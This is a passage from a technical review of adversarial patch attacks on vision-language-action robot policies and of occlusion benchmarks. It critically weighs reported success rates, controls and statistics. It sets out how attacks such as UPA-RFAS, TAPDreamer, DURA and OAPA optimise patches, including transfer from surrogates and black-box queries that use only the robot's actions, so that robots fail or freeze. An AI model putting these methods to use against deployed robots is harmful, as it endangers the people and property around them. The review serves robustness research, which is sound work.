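An attacker optimises a patch on a surrogate model and then tests it on a victim model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the victim's parameters or gradients. The patch may still work if both models extract similar features from an image, because a pattern that shifts one model's features is then likely to shift the other's.

Lu and colleagues built their attack, UPA-RFAS, on this idea. They assume that the victim's features are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's, given by a matrix $A$, plus a remainder. If the patch changes the surrogate's features by $\Delta\mathbf{z}$ and the victim's by $\Delta\mathbf{g}$, then

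$$\lVert\Delta\mathbf{g}\rVert \ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\lVert\Delta\mathbf{z}\rVert - \varepsilon$$

Here $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches any vector, and $\varepsilon$ limits how much the patch can change the remainder. A large enough shift in the surrogate's features therefore guarantees a shift in the victim's, as long as $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is not close to zero. In the paper's measurements, a linear map explained about 65 percent of the variance in the victim's features. This shows that the models are related, but not that $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is large enough, because a matrix can fit most of the variance and still shrink vectors in some directions almost to zero. The inequality also applies only to features, and a shift in features may not make the arm fail.

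UPA-RFAS optimises the patch mainly to shift the surrogate's image features as much as possible. One additional loss draws the instruction words' attention to the patch, and another makes the patch's features resemble words such as "put" or "left" instead of the actual instruction. The table shows success rates in percent, each over 400 runs, with OpenVLA as the surrogate.

| Victim | No patch | Surrogate trained on LIBERO | Surrogate trained on real-robot data |
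|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all suites | 98.25 | 5.75 | 40.25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per suite | 97.00 | 43.50 | 61.50 |
| π0 | 92.00 | 86.00 | 83.50 |

In Lu and colleagues' table, the "physical" label on the last column refers to the surrogate's training data. All the victim models in the table ran in the simulator.

OpenVLA-OFT is a retrained OpenVLA, so their shared weaknesses are unsurprising. π0 has a different backbone, training data and action head, and its score fell by only 6 to 8.5 points. These transfer tests had no random patch as a control. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, random noise alone lowered π0's score by about five points, so the optimised pattern may have contributed very little to the drop in the transfer tests.

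The losses aimed at words and attention also contributed little. The suite-specific OpenVLA-OFT models succeeded in 61.5 percent of runs under the full attack, 62.5 percent without the attention loss and 63.5 percent without the word loss. These differences are well within the sampling error of about five points. Without the feature loss, the models succeeded in 85.75 percent of runs. The attack therefore seems to transfer through general damage to the image features.

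Oddly, the attack was weaker when the researchers kept the word loss but used only verbs or only directions than when they used no word loss. Task success rose to 71.25 percent with verbs and 75 percent with directions. Perhaps a poor choice of words is worse than none, or two optimisations can differ by ten points through luck. If luck is the reason, small differences between single patches mean even less than the number of runs suggests.

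### One encoder in several robots

*TAPDreamer* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacks world action models, several of which reuse public vision encoders. The attack requires the encoder's parameters but not those of the rest of the policy. It uses six images from a single task to optimise a patch that moves the encoder's output as far as possible from its normal value, averaged over the whole image.

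The patch covered 6.5 percent of the model's input. In LIBERO, this input places the two camera views side by side, so the patch covered about 13 percent of the third-person view. The team made one patch for LIBERO and one for RoboTwin, and reused each without changes. All results are success rates in percent.

| Victim and benchmark | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
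| FastWAM, LIBERO | 97.65 | 81.45 | 0.00 |
| DreamWAM-uncond, LIBERO | 97.50 | 84.55 | 1.45 |
| DreamWAM-joint, LIBERO | 97.70 | 86.10 | 1.00 |
| FastWAM, RoboTwin | 90.86 | 79.20 | 0.00 |
| Motus, RoboTwin | 86.62 | 82.40 | 10.60 |

A random patch in the same place lowered performance by only 4 to 16 points, so the adversarial pattern caused most of the drop. DreamWAM-uncond also failed, although it does not use generated future images to choose its actions, so the attack does not depend on corrupting those images.

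Lu and colleagues traced how the damage spread through the encoder. Before the attention layer, less than 1 percent of the change, measured by squared size, lay outside the patch area. That share rose to 71 percent after the attention layer and 79 percent in the final output. With a random patch, it stayed near 1 percent throughout. At the attention layer, the positions outside the patch all received almost the same shift. Restoring that layer's clean attention weights or clean values removed most of the damage outside the patch.

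The patch adds nearly the same offset to the features of the mug, the table and the wall, so the later layers must work from a scene representation unlike anything in training. The policy may then lose track of the mug, but this differs from mistaking it for a jug because the offset isn't specific to the mug. The researchers link the shift in features to failed grasps. They also found that the model's commands recovered quickly once they removed the patch, though the physical effects of the earlier commands remained.

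### Attacks through the ancestor model

Even if a VLA is secret, an attacker can often download the public vision-language model it started from. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, optimised patches using only these public models. OpenVLA and UniVLA started from Prismatic-7B, and π0.5 started from PaliGemma-3B.

One of their objectives comes closer to attacking object identification than any other in this literature. It measures how strongly the ancestor associates a square $i$ of the image with a word $q$, such as "bowl":

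$$s_i(q) = \frac{1}{N_q}\sum_{k=1}^{N_q} \text{norm}(\mathbf{h}_i)^{\top}\mathbf{w}_{q,k}$$

The vector $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the model's internal state for that square in a middle layer. The vectors $\mathbf{w}_{q,k}$ are the ones the model uses to output the $N_q$ pieces of the word. The attack optimises the patch to lower this score for the objects, attributes and spatial relations in the instruction, especially in squares where the score is normally high. A second objective disrupts the image features in general, and a third combines the first two.

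Pang and colleagues report that patches made in this way substantially reduce the success of the descendant models. The effect is strongest on tasks where the policy must precisely locate what the instruction names. The patch might hide the bowl's identity from the network, or it might blur every object's position, since either would do the most harm on these tasks. The effect nearly vanishes when fine-tuning has greatly changed the inherited features, or when the action head refines its movement over many steps, as flow matching does.

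In their control runs, OpenVLA succeeded 68.75 percent of the time with no patch. With a patch covering 5 percent of the image, it succeeded 48.98 percent of the time when the patch was random noise and 48.15 percent when it was plain grey. The patches were placed at random and could cover the target, which probably explains much of the drop. Noise and grey did almost the same harm, so the noise's texture does not seem to matter. In this setup, an optimised patch that cut OpenVLA's success rate to 40 percent would have lowered it only about eight percentage points further than a grey patch did.

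### Attackers who see only the start of a task

Some attacks use images from complete recordings of a task. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) allowed the attacker only the first 10 to 40 images of a run. The attacker then had to use one unchanging patch for the rest of the run. This is a different team from the one behind the 2024 attacks on OpenVLA.

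The method uses the model's attention maps to find the part of the image that matters most for the instruction and places the patch there. The pattern is optimised to move the attention of nouns such as "bowl" away from where it was and to make the robot's hand change direction sharply. The attack is not black-box, because the attacker needs the attention maps and other internal information to optimise the patch.

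On average, 81.0 percent of OpenVLA's runs on LIBERO failed with the first 30 images, and 58.7 percent failed with only the first ten. These figures include runs that would have failed anyway; in other tests of OpenVLA, about a quarter of runs failed without an attack. The action-error attack from 2024 had made every run fail under better conditions, but only about 59 percent failed when it was restricted to 30 images and the same short optimisation.

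When Wang and colleagues removed the loss that shifts the nouns' attention, the average failure rate with 30 images fell from 81 to 64 percent. That loss therefore contributes to the attack, unlike its counterpart in UPA-RFAS. In the attention maps, the peak for "bowl" moved from the bowl to the background or the edge of the patch. This shift is unsurprising, since the optimisation rewarded it, and the researchers treat attention only as a stand-in for how the model connects words to objects.

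Ordinary occlusion could also explain part of the effect. The region with the most attention often contains the target or the arm, so the patch may have hidden one of them. Attention-based placement caused more failures than random placement, but the experiments did not test a plain patch in the same spot.

### Attackers who see only the robot's actions

Han, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, went further and gave the attacker no information about the policy's internals. Their attack, DURA, submits images and instructions to the policy and reads the movements it returns. It tries many random variations of a patch and shifts the design towards those that bring the robot's movement closer to one the attacker has chosen, such as standing still. An image generator keeps the patch looking like a normal picture.

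DURA requires many queries. By default, it makes 100 changes to the patch and tests 2,048 variations for each, or 204,800 in all. At OpenVLA's speed of about six actions per second, this would take more than nine hours even if each variation needed only one image. An attacker could do this with a copy of the model or an unmonitored connection to it, but could hardly do it by watching a robot at work.

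| Victim | Failures without patch | With an ordinary picture as patch | With DURA, from actions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 39.5% | 86.0% |
| π0-FAST | 14.5% | 20.8% | 100% |

For OpenVLA, the ordinary picture raised the failure rate by 16 percentage points, and optimisation raised it by another 46.5. Han and colleagues conclude that the optimised pattern, not the mere presence of a patch, caused the failures. Their control supports this for most of the increase, but the ordinary picture accounted for about a quarter of it.

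DURA targets a movement rather than an object. A robot that stands still in front of a cup has failed its task, but that is not evidence that it mistook the cup for something else.

### A patch beneath a chosen object

In all the simulated tests above, the software pasted the patch onto the image. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead places it in the simulated scene as a flat square, 25 centimetres wide, beneath an object that the robot has to move. Both cameras see the same square in perspective, partly hidden by the objects standing on it. The square does not hide the target and the arm cannot bump into it, which rules out two common alternative explanations for a failure.

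The attack is called OAPA, for object-associated patch attack. The researchers optimised the pattern on FastWAM with the ten tasks of the Long suite. FastWAM computes 32 actions at a time, and each has an internal vector just before the network converts it into a movement. If $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{h}_p$ are all these vectors together without and with the patch, one version of OAPA maximises the cosine distance

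$$D = 1-\cos(\mathbf{h}_p,\mathbf{h})$$

Another version uses both the direction and size of the difference, and the two versions gave similar results. The attack does not specify a wrong movement or object.

The table gives success rates in percent for the cosine version, with 400 runs per policy and condition. The last three columns give results for the same optimised patch placed elsewhere on the tabletop.

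| Policy | No patch | Random pattern beneath object | Optimised pattern beneath object | Optimised, lower left | Optimised, centre | Optimised, lower right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (surrogate) | 95.50 | 62.25 | 32.50 | 73.25 | 78.25 | 85.75 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 36.75 | 82.50 | 81.25 | 91.00 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 38.75 | 82.25 | 74.75 | 90.75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 50.00 | 87.00 | 78.00 | 85.50 |
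| π0 | 93.00 | 76.25 | 26.00 | 77.00 | 50.50 | 82.50 |

π0 succeeded in 93.00 percent of runs without a patch, 76.25 percent with a random pattern on a square beneath the object, and 26.00 percent with the optimised pattern, with 400 runs in each condition. The presence of an unfamiliar square therefore accounts for 16.75 points of the loss, and the optimised pattern accounts for the other 50.25 points, or three quarters of the total.

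The results behind this average differ widely between suites. On Long, π0's success rate fell from 85 to 44 percent with the random square and to 7 percent with the optimised one, so the square itself did slightly more harm than the optimised pattern. On Spatial, the random square lowered success by only two points, and the optimised pattern lowered it by another 47.

The presence of the square affected FastWAM more than the pattern on it, even though the attackers had designed the pattern on this model. The random square lowered its success rate by 33.25 points, and the optimised pattern lowered it by another 29.75. On Spatial, FastWAM succeeded in 55 percent of runs with the random square, 49 percent with the cosine version and 58 percent with the other version. With 100 runs each, these results are indistinguishable. The drop caused by the random square suggests that an ordinary object,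 such as a bright mat under a bowl, could make a robot fail without any attacker.

Liu and colleagues also adapted earlier attacks to the same square and the same surrogate. TAPDreamer had reduced FastWAM's success rate to zero when pasted into a corner of the image. As a square on the table, it left FastWAM with a success rate of 41.5 percent, 21 points lower than with the random square. On the four victim models, success rates were within four points of those with the random square. These results come from a rival team's version of TAPDreamer, but the attack could plausibly be weaker on the table, where the square looks smaller and distorted and moves across the wrist camera's image.

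DRIFT, which attacks the first step of movement generation, did better. A DRIFT patch made on FastWAM reduced π0's success rate to 34.75 percent, compared with 74.5 percent for TAPDreamer. OpenVLA-OFT does not share FastWAM's encoder, so a common encoder cannot fully explain why OAPA worked against it. The policies may resemble each other for another reason, such as training on the same LIBERO demonstrations. If so, the patches might transfer less well to robots trained on different scenes, which these experiments do not test.

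### Does the position matter more than the pattern?

Moving the optimised patch from the object to another part of the table made it less effective in every case. For π0, the success rate rose from 26.00 to 50.50 percent with the patch in the centre and to 82.50 percent with it at the lower right. For FastWAM, the optimised patch did less harm at any of the three other positions than a random square did beneath the object.

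These results don't establish that a patch works best when it interferes with the evidence about its target, because the attackers optimised the patch only beneath the first object to be moved. The test also includes no random squares at the other three positions, so it doesn't show how much the pattern adds there. Testing a patch optimised for random places on the table in both settings would separate the advantage of the position from the effect of optimising the patch there.

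OAPA's dependence on position could also come from how much of the wrist camera's image the patch occupies at the moment of grasping, regardless of which object is on top of it. Just before a grasp, a 25-centimetre square beneath the object will fill much of that image, while a patch at the edge of the table may not appear in it at all.

### Disruption of one object

Six tasks in the Long suite require the robot to move two objects. Liu and colleagues put the patch, with its pattern unchanged, beneath the second object and ran each of the five policies 60 times. With the cosine version of the patch, seven of the 300 runs succeeded, and the robot had handled the first object correctly in 265 of the 293 failed runs (90.4 percent). With the other version, it had done so in 253 of 290 failed runs.

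The counts imply that the robot completed the first part in 272 of 300 runs, and then completed the second in seven of those 272, or 2.6 percent. A patch that harmed both parts equally could not produce this. If each part succeeded independently with probability $p$, the share of failed runs in which only the first part had succeeded would be

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p^2} = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

which is always below one half. The patch was also on the table while the robot handled the first object, so having it in the scene was not enough to stop the robot from working. This is good evidence of a local disruption.

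The published count records only that the robot dealt with the first object and failed the task as a whole, so it is not evidence of mistaken identity. The hand may have approached the right object and closed too early, dropped it, stopped in mid-air or gone back to the first object. According to the researchers, the videos show that most failures happened while the robot was handling the second object, but most of these explanations remain possible. Records of what the gripper touched, like those in LIBERO-VPro, would show whether the robot mistook one object for another.

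Another problem is that the patch was always on the second object. By the time the robot turns to it, small errors have had longer to build up, the arm may be in a less familiar position, and less time remains. The order alone cannot explain a success rate of 2.6 percent, since the policies complete 85 to 98 percent of Long tasks without a patch. But it could make the second part of the task more vulnerable to any disturbance, wherever it appears.

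Three further conditions would help test whether an attacker can choose which object to disrupt: a random square beneath the second object, the optimised patch at a neutral place on the table, and the same tasks with the order of the objects reversed. The claim would be much stronger if the failures followed the patch in the reversed tasks. The evidence is currently weakest for π0, which completed the first part of the task in only 41 of its 59 failed runs.

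### Patterns on the object itself

*Tex3D* and *UniTexture*, two attacks from 2026, put the adversarial pattern on an object's surface instead of on a separate square. Liu and colleagues note that this keeps the pattern consistent across camera views but ties it to one object's shape, whereas their own square can go under any object.

Such textures are a borderline case for this subject because they change how the object itself looks, whereas an adversarial patch leaves the object unchanged and adds misleading evidence beside it. If someone repaints a red mug to look like a tin of soup, a robot told to "pick up the red mug" has some reason to hesitate. The fair control is the same mug with an ordinary new design that differs just as much from the old one. Failures with that design would measure how well the policy copes with unfamiliar objects, and only the additional failures with the adversarial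 texture would count as adversarial.

A texture could also test object identification more clearly than a patch. Because it moves with its object, an experimenter can put it on the target or a neighbouring object and see which one the robot's hand approaches. If the hand goes to whichever object carries the texture, that would be evidence that the attack makes the model choose the wrong object.

### Trials on real robots

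Two of these teams give success rates for real arms, with 50 trials per condition.

| Attack | Arm and policy | Task | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAPDreamer | SO-101, FastWAM | put a banana in a bowl | 92% | 0% |
| TAPDreamer | SO-101, DreamWAM | put a banana in a bowl | 80% | 20% |
| Patch made from the start of the task | ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro, OpenVLA | put a bottle in a pot | 72% | 12% |
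| Patch made from the start of the task | ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro, OpenVLA | move a toy tiger between bowls | 58% | 8% |

The drops are far too large to be due to chance. With 50 trials, zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to 7 percent, and ten successes are compatible with a true rate of 11 to 33 percent.

The other evidence is more limited. UPA-RFAS made a robot fail in all nine runs, three for each of three tasks, but that result is still compatible with the robot having a success rate of up to 30 percent. Based on the videos, UPA-RFAS reports that the patch's position made no difference, which contrasts with OAPA's simulated results but rests on very few runs. Liu and colleagues printed both versions of OAPA and state that they disrupted a real robot, but give no counts in the main text.

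Attacks can be weaker, equally effective or stronger on a real arm than in simulation. The 2024 action-error attack made every simulated run fail but only about 43 percent of those on a real arm. TAPDreamer was as effective against FastWAM on the real arm as in simulation, but somewhat weaker against DreamWAM, which kept a quarter of its original success rate. The patch made from the start of the task left OpenVLA with 14 to 17 percent of its original success rate on the real arm, compared with about 25 percent in simulation if about three quarters of undisturbed runs succeed there. These comparisons are rough because the tasks, cameras and patch sizes also differed. On the ROKAE arm, for instance, the patch was an 18-centimetre print on a stand that kept it facing the camera.

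Lu and colleagues argue in their UPA-RFAS paper that patches are less effective on real robots because the machinery smooths out wrong movements. This may be true, but the "physical" scores they want to explain come from simulated runs, so the difference between their two columns must have another cause, most likely the surrogate's training data.

The main real-robot results also give no success rates for plain patches, although TAPDreamer shows a real run with a white square the same size as its adversarial patch. In simulation, a plain square lowered success rates by 4 to 33 points, depending on the policy and the position. A loss of that size would not explain a fall from 92 percent to zero, but it could explain much of the smaller drop in 2024.

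In DURA's demonstration on a Franka arm, the robot was putting a slice of bread into a basket when the experimenters brought a printed patch into view, and the arm stopped. It resumed when they took the patch away and stopped again when they brought it back, so it is very unlikely that the arm stopped for an unrelated reason. A blank sheet of paper would have been a useful comparison.

No one counted how often the robot approached the wrong object in these trials. Wang and colleagues describe "incorrect object interactions" in photographs of their attacked robot, which could mean it chose the wrong object or handled the right one badly. An overhead camera recorded every run with that arm, so someone could sort the 90 failures under attack by the first object the gripper touched.

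## Partial occlusion

Even without an attacker, another object, the robot's own arm or dirt on the lens can block the camera's view of part of the target. Experimenters also simulate occlusion by masking part of the camera image. All four remove visual information, but they differ in how the robot could recover it and in how else they affect the task.

| What hides the target | How it behaves | Where the evidence may still be available | Can it obstruct the arm? |
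|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the scene | Keeps its place in the room | In another camera's view, or from a new position of the same camera | Yes |
| Robot's own arm | Moves with the task and appears in the demonstrations | In the wrist view, in an earlier image, or once the arm has moved | No |
| Dirt on the lens | Keeps its place in one camera's image | In the other camera's view | No |
| Mask drawn on the image | Follows whatever rule the software applies | In any view or image that the software leaves alone | No |

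A policy's training data often include images of the robot's arm blocking objects, because the arm passes between them and the third-person camera. The data may not include other obstructions, such as a cereal box left in front of a mug.

### Measuring how much is hidden

Occlusion severity is the fraction of the target's visible area that the occluder hides:

$$S_{\text{occ}} = \frac{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{visible}}}{A_{\text{full}}}$$

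If a mug covers 2,000 pixels without the occluder and 700 with it, the severity is (2,000 − 700) / 2,000, or 0.65. A simulator can compute this exactly by rendering the scene with and without the occluder and counting the mug's pixels in each image.

The formula treats all pixels alike. Suppose the handle accounts for 200 of the mug's 2,000 pixels. A pen holder that hides only the handle has a severity of 0.1, yet the camera then shows nothing about where to grasp. A box that hides 1,300 pixels of the mug's body has a severity of 0.65 and may leave the handle in full view. Severity is therefore a better guide to how hard the mug is to find than to how hard it is to grasp correctly.

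### Why one view cannot settle the matter

Engineers call a task partially observable when the current observation does not determine the state of the scene. If a box hides the handle, a mug with its handle on the left and one with its handle on the right can produce the same image. A policy that receives only this image has no way to respond differently to the two scenes. With one attempt, its highest possible success rate is

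$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{s} P(s\mid o)\,P(\text{success}\mid a,s)$$

where $o$ is the image, $s$ a scene that could have produced it and $a$ a movement. If both directions are equally likely and each grasp works for only one of them, the limit is 50 percent, however good the network is.

If a mug's handle is hidden but points right in 90 percent of the scenes, a policy that always reaches right will succeed 90 percent of the time. Object positions in LIBERO are nearly fixed, so a policy can score well there in the same way. To do better, a robot needs an earlier image, a second camera, a new viewpoint or a second attempt.

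### How LIBERO-Occ hides objects

*LIBERO-Occ* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of physical occlusion for VLAs. Its software reads the LIBERO task file to find the objects and places that matter, such as the bowl and the plate. It then draws a line from the third-person camera to one of them and places another object from the LIBERO library on that line. It leaves out objects that could be mistaken for those in the task.

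Each scene has to pass three checks. The occluder must hide enough of the target without making it almost invisible. It must not collide with anything when the scene is set up. The task must still succeed when the software replays the original human demonstration in the new scene.

The benchmark has 2,000 scenes, 50 for each of the 40 LIBERO tasks. The occluder hides the object to be moved in 900 scenes, the destination in 750 and both in 350. The table gives success rates in percent for models that receive only the third-person image.

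| Model | Original LIBERO | LIBERO-Occ | Object hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 88.25 | 57.10 | 47.78 | 81.87 | 28.00 |
| OpenVLA | 92.65 | 40.65 | 28.89 | 67.47 | 13.43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.75 | 47.95 | 35.22 | 77.87 | 16.57 |
| π0 | 89.25 | 49.30 | 40.78 | 70.80 | 25.14 |
| π0.5 | 90.00 | 40.55 | 29.78 | 67.87 | 9.71 |

Hiding the object hurt performance far more than hiding its destination. Li and colleagues explain that grasping an object requires knowing its precise position, while a bowl can be placed almost anywhere on a plate. The groups may also differ in task difficulty.

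Hiding both the object and the destination lowered π0.5's success rate more than the separate effects would predict. The model kept 33 percent of its original success rate with only the object hidden and 75 percent with only the destination hidden. Applying both reductions to the original rate would give a success rate of about 22 percent, but the observed rate was 9.71 percent.

The benchmark also labels scenes as light, medium or heavy relative to the other scenes in the same suite. The quarter of scenes with the lowest severity counts as light, and the quarter with the highest counts as heavy.

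| Suite | Light: severity up to | Heavy: severity above |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Object | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Goal | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Long | 0.43 | 0.80 |

A bowl that is 55 percent hidden therefore counts as light occlusion in Spatial but medium in Goal. Readers can reasonably compare light with heavy scenes within one suite, but not light scenes across suites.

### What a second view adds

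Adding the real wrist image raised the models' success by 2.2 to 8.3 points on the original LIBERO tasks and by 22.1 to 45.5 points on LIBERO-Occ. Li and colleagues conclude that occlusion exposes a hidden dependence on the wrist view.

The one-camera π0.5 in LIBERO-Occ had almost certainly learned to work without a wrist camera, although that wording would fit a model that had trained with two cameras and then lost one. It scored 90.00 percent on undisturbed tasks. In *LIBERO-VPro*, removing the wrist image from models trained with it left success rates of 15.31 percent for OpenVLA-OFT, 7.62 percent for π0 and 2.19 percent for π0.5, even though nothing hid the target. Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the models themselves, on the same demonstrations.

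The comparison is therefore most likely between policies trained with one camera and policies trained with two. It shows that a second view is much more valuable when something blocks the first, but not that the one-camera policies depended on the second view, which they never had.

### Is the hidden evidence the cause?

The occluder in LIBERO-Occ hides the target and also adds an unexpected object near where the hand has to work, so the arm may hit it. The replay check confirms only that the demonstrator's path is clear, and a policy may take a slightly different path.

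Some of the evidence suggests that occlusion lowers success because it hides the target. Success generally fell as the occlusion became more severe, and supplying the real wrist image restored much of the lost success even though the occluder was still on the table. Fei and colleagues had also found that adding objects does little harm by itself to several models.

An object can block the arm's movement as well as the camera's view. *LIBERO-VPro* placed an object across the usual path of the hand, and π0.5's success rate fell from 97.2 to 36.00 percent, with both cameras working. Physical obstruction could also explain the LIBERO-Occ results. Rising severity does not rule this out, because a larger occluder, or one closer to the target, hides more and also leaves less room for the hand.

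*LIBERO-VPro* also masked 25 to 100 percent of the target in the image, without adding any objects. The results are percentages averaged over several degrees and timings of masking.

| Model | Undisturbed | Target masked | Destination masked | Gripper or contact area masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0 | 91.28 | 54.34 | 16.23 |
| π0 | 92.5 | 81.00 | 87.50 | 71.59 |
| π0.5 | 97.2 | 93.41 | 95.66 | 47.54 |

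Masking the target lowered π0.5's score by less than four points, while LIBERO-Occ's physical occluders lowered it by 49. Masking the destination harmed OpenVLA-OFT more than masking the target did, but the reverse was true in LIBERO-Occ.

The tests differ in several ways that could explain this. The models in *LIBERO-VPro* had two cameras, and some of its masks covered the target for only part of the run. A mask that follows a bowl's outline also shows where the bowl is, unlike a box placed in front of it.

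The last column suggests another explanation. An object between the camera and the bowl will also hide the gripper when it reaches the bowl. When *LIBERO-VPro* masked different areas around the hand, masking the gripper harmed performance most for all six models tested. Some failures in LIBERO-Occ may therefore come from losing sight of the gripper rather than the target, so a policy could identify the correct bowl and still close the gripper in the wrong place. The severity formula does not account for occlusion of the gripper.

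A control would settle much of this by placing the same occluder at the same distance from the target but to one side, where it hides nothing from the camera. If π0.5 succeeded in 85 percent of these runs, occlusion would account for most of the drop to 40.55 percent. If it succeeded in only 55 percent, the extra object would account for most of it. Switching off collisions for the occluder, which is easy in a simulator, would show how much of the remaining drop comes from physical contact with it.

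LIBERO-Occ also records only whether the task succeeded, not which object the arm grasped.

### Masks that ignore the target

Occlusion was the most damaging of the 22 disturbances in LIBERO-MOR. Under occlusion, the seven models' relative robustness averaged 32.70 percent and ranged from 22.78 to 44.16 percent.

The occluder in this test is a randomly generated polygon on the camera image. Chen and colleagues list its size as a "target coverage fraction" of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, which most likely means the intended share of the image. It could also mean the share of the target object that the polygon hides, but they use the same term for splashes of water, milk, coffee or juice in another test, where it can hardly refer to an object.

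If so, a setting of 0.4 does not measure how much of the target object is hidden. A polygon that covers 40 percent of the image may hide the whole mug in one run and the gripper or the plate instead in the next. The table shows success rates in percent for five of the models, with the strongest splash for comparison.

| Model | Undisturbed | Polygon 0.1 | Polygon 0.2 | Polygon 0.4 | Splash 0.36 |
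|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.0 | 45.0 | 21.5 | 53.5 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.0 | 41.5 | 20.5 | 55.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 52.0 | 42.0 | 19.0 | 49.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 41.5 | 17.5 | 7.5 | 26.0 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 28.0 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 |

GR00T's drop from 95.0 to 57.0 percent is hard to interpret, because barely visible disturbances lowered its performance by about 30 points in the same benchmark. Its further fall to 20.5 percent is better evidence that hiding more of the image does more harm.

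The type of occlusion matters as well as the area it covers. π0.5 and GR00T succeeded more than twice as often with a splash as with the polygon, which was nearly the same size, probably because liquid leaves gaps or lets some of the scene show through, while the polygon removes one solid region. UniVLA did almost equally badly with both, so this difference depends on the model.

### A physical occluder on a real table

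Ding and colleagues tested occlusion on a real xArm 6 with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. A physical object hid about 25 percent of the target. Because their model, Mind-VLA, was trained on features of the whole named object, it might be able to infer the hidden part. The control model had the same architecture but used features of the entire scene for part of this training.

The table gives success rates in percent, with 30 trials for each task and condition.

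| Task | Mind-VLA, clear | Mind-VLA, occluded | Control, clear | Control, occluded | OpenVLA, clear | OpenVLA, occluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up banana | 70 | 57 | 63 | 27 | 33 | 3 |
| Pick up potato | 57 | 43 | 37 | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| Close drawer | 73 | 63 | 70 | 37 | 40 | 10 |

Across the three tasks, occlusion reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 28 to 7 percent and the control's from 57 to 28 percent. Success on a real robot can therefore drop sharply when a quarter of the target is hidden, even if the model has a wrist camera, as the control did.

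Mind-VLA succeeded in 54 percent of the occluded trials, 26 points more than the control. With 90 trials for each model, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But Mind-VLA was also ten points better without occlusion. Its additional advantage under occlusion is about 17 points, give or take about 20, so the trials do not establish that its training helps specifically with hidden objects.

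Ding and colleagues also counted any contact between the arm and the occluder as a failure, even if the policy had recognised the banana correctly. The clear trials had no occluder to hit, so the drop in success reflects collisions as well as poor recognition.

### Imagining the missing view

Li and colleagues propose a way to cope with occlusion without extra hardware, called Viewpoint Imagination (VIM). The model first generates the image that a wrist camera might show, and then uses this image along with the real one to choose a movement:

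$$p(\hat{o}^c, a \mid o, l) = p(\hat{o}^c \mid o, l)\; p(a \mid o, \hat{o}^c, l)$$

Here $o$ is the real third-person image, $l$ the instruction, $\hat{o}^c$ the imagined wrist image and $a$ the action chunk. The researchers started from UniVLA's world model, a network trained to predict images. They trained it to produce first wrist views, then views and actions together.

VIM succeeded in 65.05 percent of the LIBERO-Occ runs, compared with 57.10 percent for UniVLA, the best of the other models. VIM's success rate rose to 74.00 percent when it used the real wrist image instead of the imagined one. The imagined view was therefore useful, but the success rate was about nine points lower with it than with a real one.

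An imagined view contains no new evidence about the scene, because the model computes it from the image and instruction it already has. It can help only if it leads the model to use the visible parts better or draw on similar scenes from its training. If a box completely hides which way the handle points, the direction shown in the imagined view is a guess. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guess may be wrong when little is visible.

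LIBERO-Occ makes such guesses easier because it keeps the original starting positions. A model that has memorized where the bowl usually stands can draw it there without using the rim visible behind the box. Moving the bowl to an unusual place would show whether the model draws it in the new position.

Some of the gain seems to come from the imagined views themselves. In a smaller test of 400 runs, UniVLA's success rate rose from 55.25 to 62.00 percent when it received VIM's imagined views. The full VIM model reached 65.00 percent, but its three-point lead over UniVLA with those views is within sampling error.

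Two other versions are less informative. Success fell to 36.25 percent without the separate training stage for wrist views. It fell to zero when the researchers stopped training the image output in the second stage, but this was because the model no longer produced valid images, so the result is weak evidence about the value of imagination.

The comparison may also be unfair. Li and colleagues state that all models used the same demonstrations, but they describe VIM's input in the first training stage as the "occluded front view". If that includes scenes with added occluders, VIM had training that the other models lacked. If it refers only to the arm and objects blocking the view as usual, the comparison is fair in this respect.

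### Moving the camera

Moving the camera can provide evidence that the original image lacks. *EgoReveal* (Kurihara, Tanaka et al., 2026) uses two robot arms, one with a camera and one with a gripper. The system was trained on recordings from people wearing smart glasses as they moved their heads to look around an obstacle. It is not a VLA, since it identifies the target from a reference picture instead of an instruction.

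The camera arm moves while the software measures the visible area of the target. If $S_t$ is this area in image $t$, the software computes its average change over the last $k$ images:

$$\Delta S^{(k)} = \frac{S_t - S_{t-k}}{k}$$

Once the change is close to zero, the system treats the view as clear, locates points on the object in three dimensions and starts the grasp. The change would also be zero if the camera stopped behind the obstacle, so the rule works only if the learned camera movement is good.

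| Version | Soft toy | Towel | New obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | 35% | 45% | 30% |
| Moving camera, grasp after a fixed time | 55% | 70% | 50% |
| Moving camera, grasp when the view is clear | 85% | 90% | 70% |

With the fixed camera, the software often placed its points on the obstacle, and the gripper then reached for a place unrelated to the target. This is more direct evidence of a recognition error than any of the VLA results, because the points show where the system located the target before the gripper moved. The same error could plausibly occur inside a VLA, but a VLA produces no such points to inspect.

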